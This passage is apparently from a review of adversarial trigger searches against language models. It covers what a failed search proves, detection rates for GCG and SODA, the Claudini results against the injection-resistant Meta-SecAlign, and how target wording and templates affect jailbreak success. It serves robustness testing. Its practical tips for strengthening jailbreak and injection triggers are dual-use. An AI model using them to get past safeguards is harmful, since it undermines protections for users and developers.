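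A developer testing whether a model is robust can make the same mistake. Finding a working trigger proves that one exists, but a search can fail for several reasons. Skapars and colleagues list three for their own task: the input may not exist, it may have a different length, or the search may have missed it. A search for an adversarial trigger may also fail because of the choice of target text, since the model might give the unwanted answer in other words.

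How much a failure should change one's opinion depends on how often the search finds triggers that do exist. If it finds a share $d$ of them, and the probability before the search that a trigger exists is $p$, then the probability after a failed search is

$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

| Share of existing triggers that the search finds | $p = 50\%$ | $p = 90\%$ | $p = 99\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
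| 90% | 9% | 47% | 91% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% | 98% |
| 12% | 47% | 89% | 99% |

If a search finds only 12% of existing triggers, about GCG's rate in the recovery test, its failure gives the developer almost no evidence that there is no trigger. Even if a search that finds 90% of them fails, a trigger probably still exists if one was very likely at the start. With $10^{67}$ or more possible triggers, the developer often has good reason to start with a high probability that one exists.

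Skapars and colleagues propose using failed searches as evidence against false claims that a model produced a harmful text. SODA finds about 90% of four-token inputs within 1,000 steps, so if it finds none, they would conclude with 90% confidence that any input that produced the text had a different length. That confidence is about right if a four-token input had a 50% chance before the search, but too high if there was already strong reason to suspect one.

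The detection rate also has to be measured on the model under test. At seven tokens, SODA finds 86.7% of the inputs on TinyStories-33M but only 2.9% on Qwen. A defence could widen such a gap, for example by making gradients misleading without removing the triggers that work. Developers can estimate the rate by hiding a known trigger in a copy of the defended model and checking whether the search finds it, but a planted trigger may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident.

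In *Claudini*, a model's apparent robustness disappeared when the search improved. The researchers tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it reads, on 50 cases with a harmless one-word target. The best tuned version of a published method succeeded in 82% of the cases. The agents' best algorithms, developed on other models with random targets, succeeded in all 50. The published method's nine failures were therefore not evidence that the model could resist the attack.

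On an eight-billion-parameter version of the same model, the best algorithm left four cases (8%) unsolved. This result alone does not show whether a trigger exists in those cases. *Claudini* argues that a new defence should at least withstand searches that AI agents have developed automatically. Passing such a test would show that a trigger is harder to find by known means, but not that none exists.

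### Low loss and judged success

A low loss does not guarantee that the model produces the target. Suppose a target has ten tokens and an average loss of 0.6 per token. If the loss is the same for every token, each has a probability of 55%, and a model that always writes its most likely token produces the whole target. But the average is also 0.6 if nine tokens are certain and the first carries all the loss. That first token then has a probability of only 0.25%, so the model will almost certainly begin with a different token and fail to produce the target.

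Over many runs, the loss is still a good guide to which optimiser works best. Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the 14 optimisers by loss and by how harmful a separate model judged the responses to be, and the two rankings agreed closely (correlation 0.90). The loss agreed even more closely with how well the responses matched the target text (0.96). Some of the 14 methods are very weak, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, so these correlations do not show that a small difference in loss between two good methods leads to a difference in success.

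The ranking by loss can also change between development cases and new ones. In a separate *Claudini* experiment on a model that screens requests for safety, published methods reached lower losses than the agents' algorithms on the development case but succeeded less often on new cases.

For jailbreaks, the choice of target can matter more than how well the search minimises the loss. Ben-Tov and Sharif kept the optimiser fixed, changed one other part of the setup at a time, and measured how well each trigger worked on 100 new requests. Replacing the standard target with wording closer to the model's own style raised the median score by more than half. Adding further terms to the loss brought no consistent gain. A handwritten template around the request gave the highest scores, but most of that success came from the template rather than the search. Even if noise helped a search reach the global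 minimum of the standard loss, it would not fix the weakness of the standard target.
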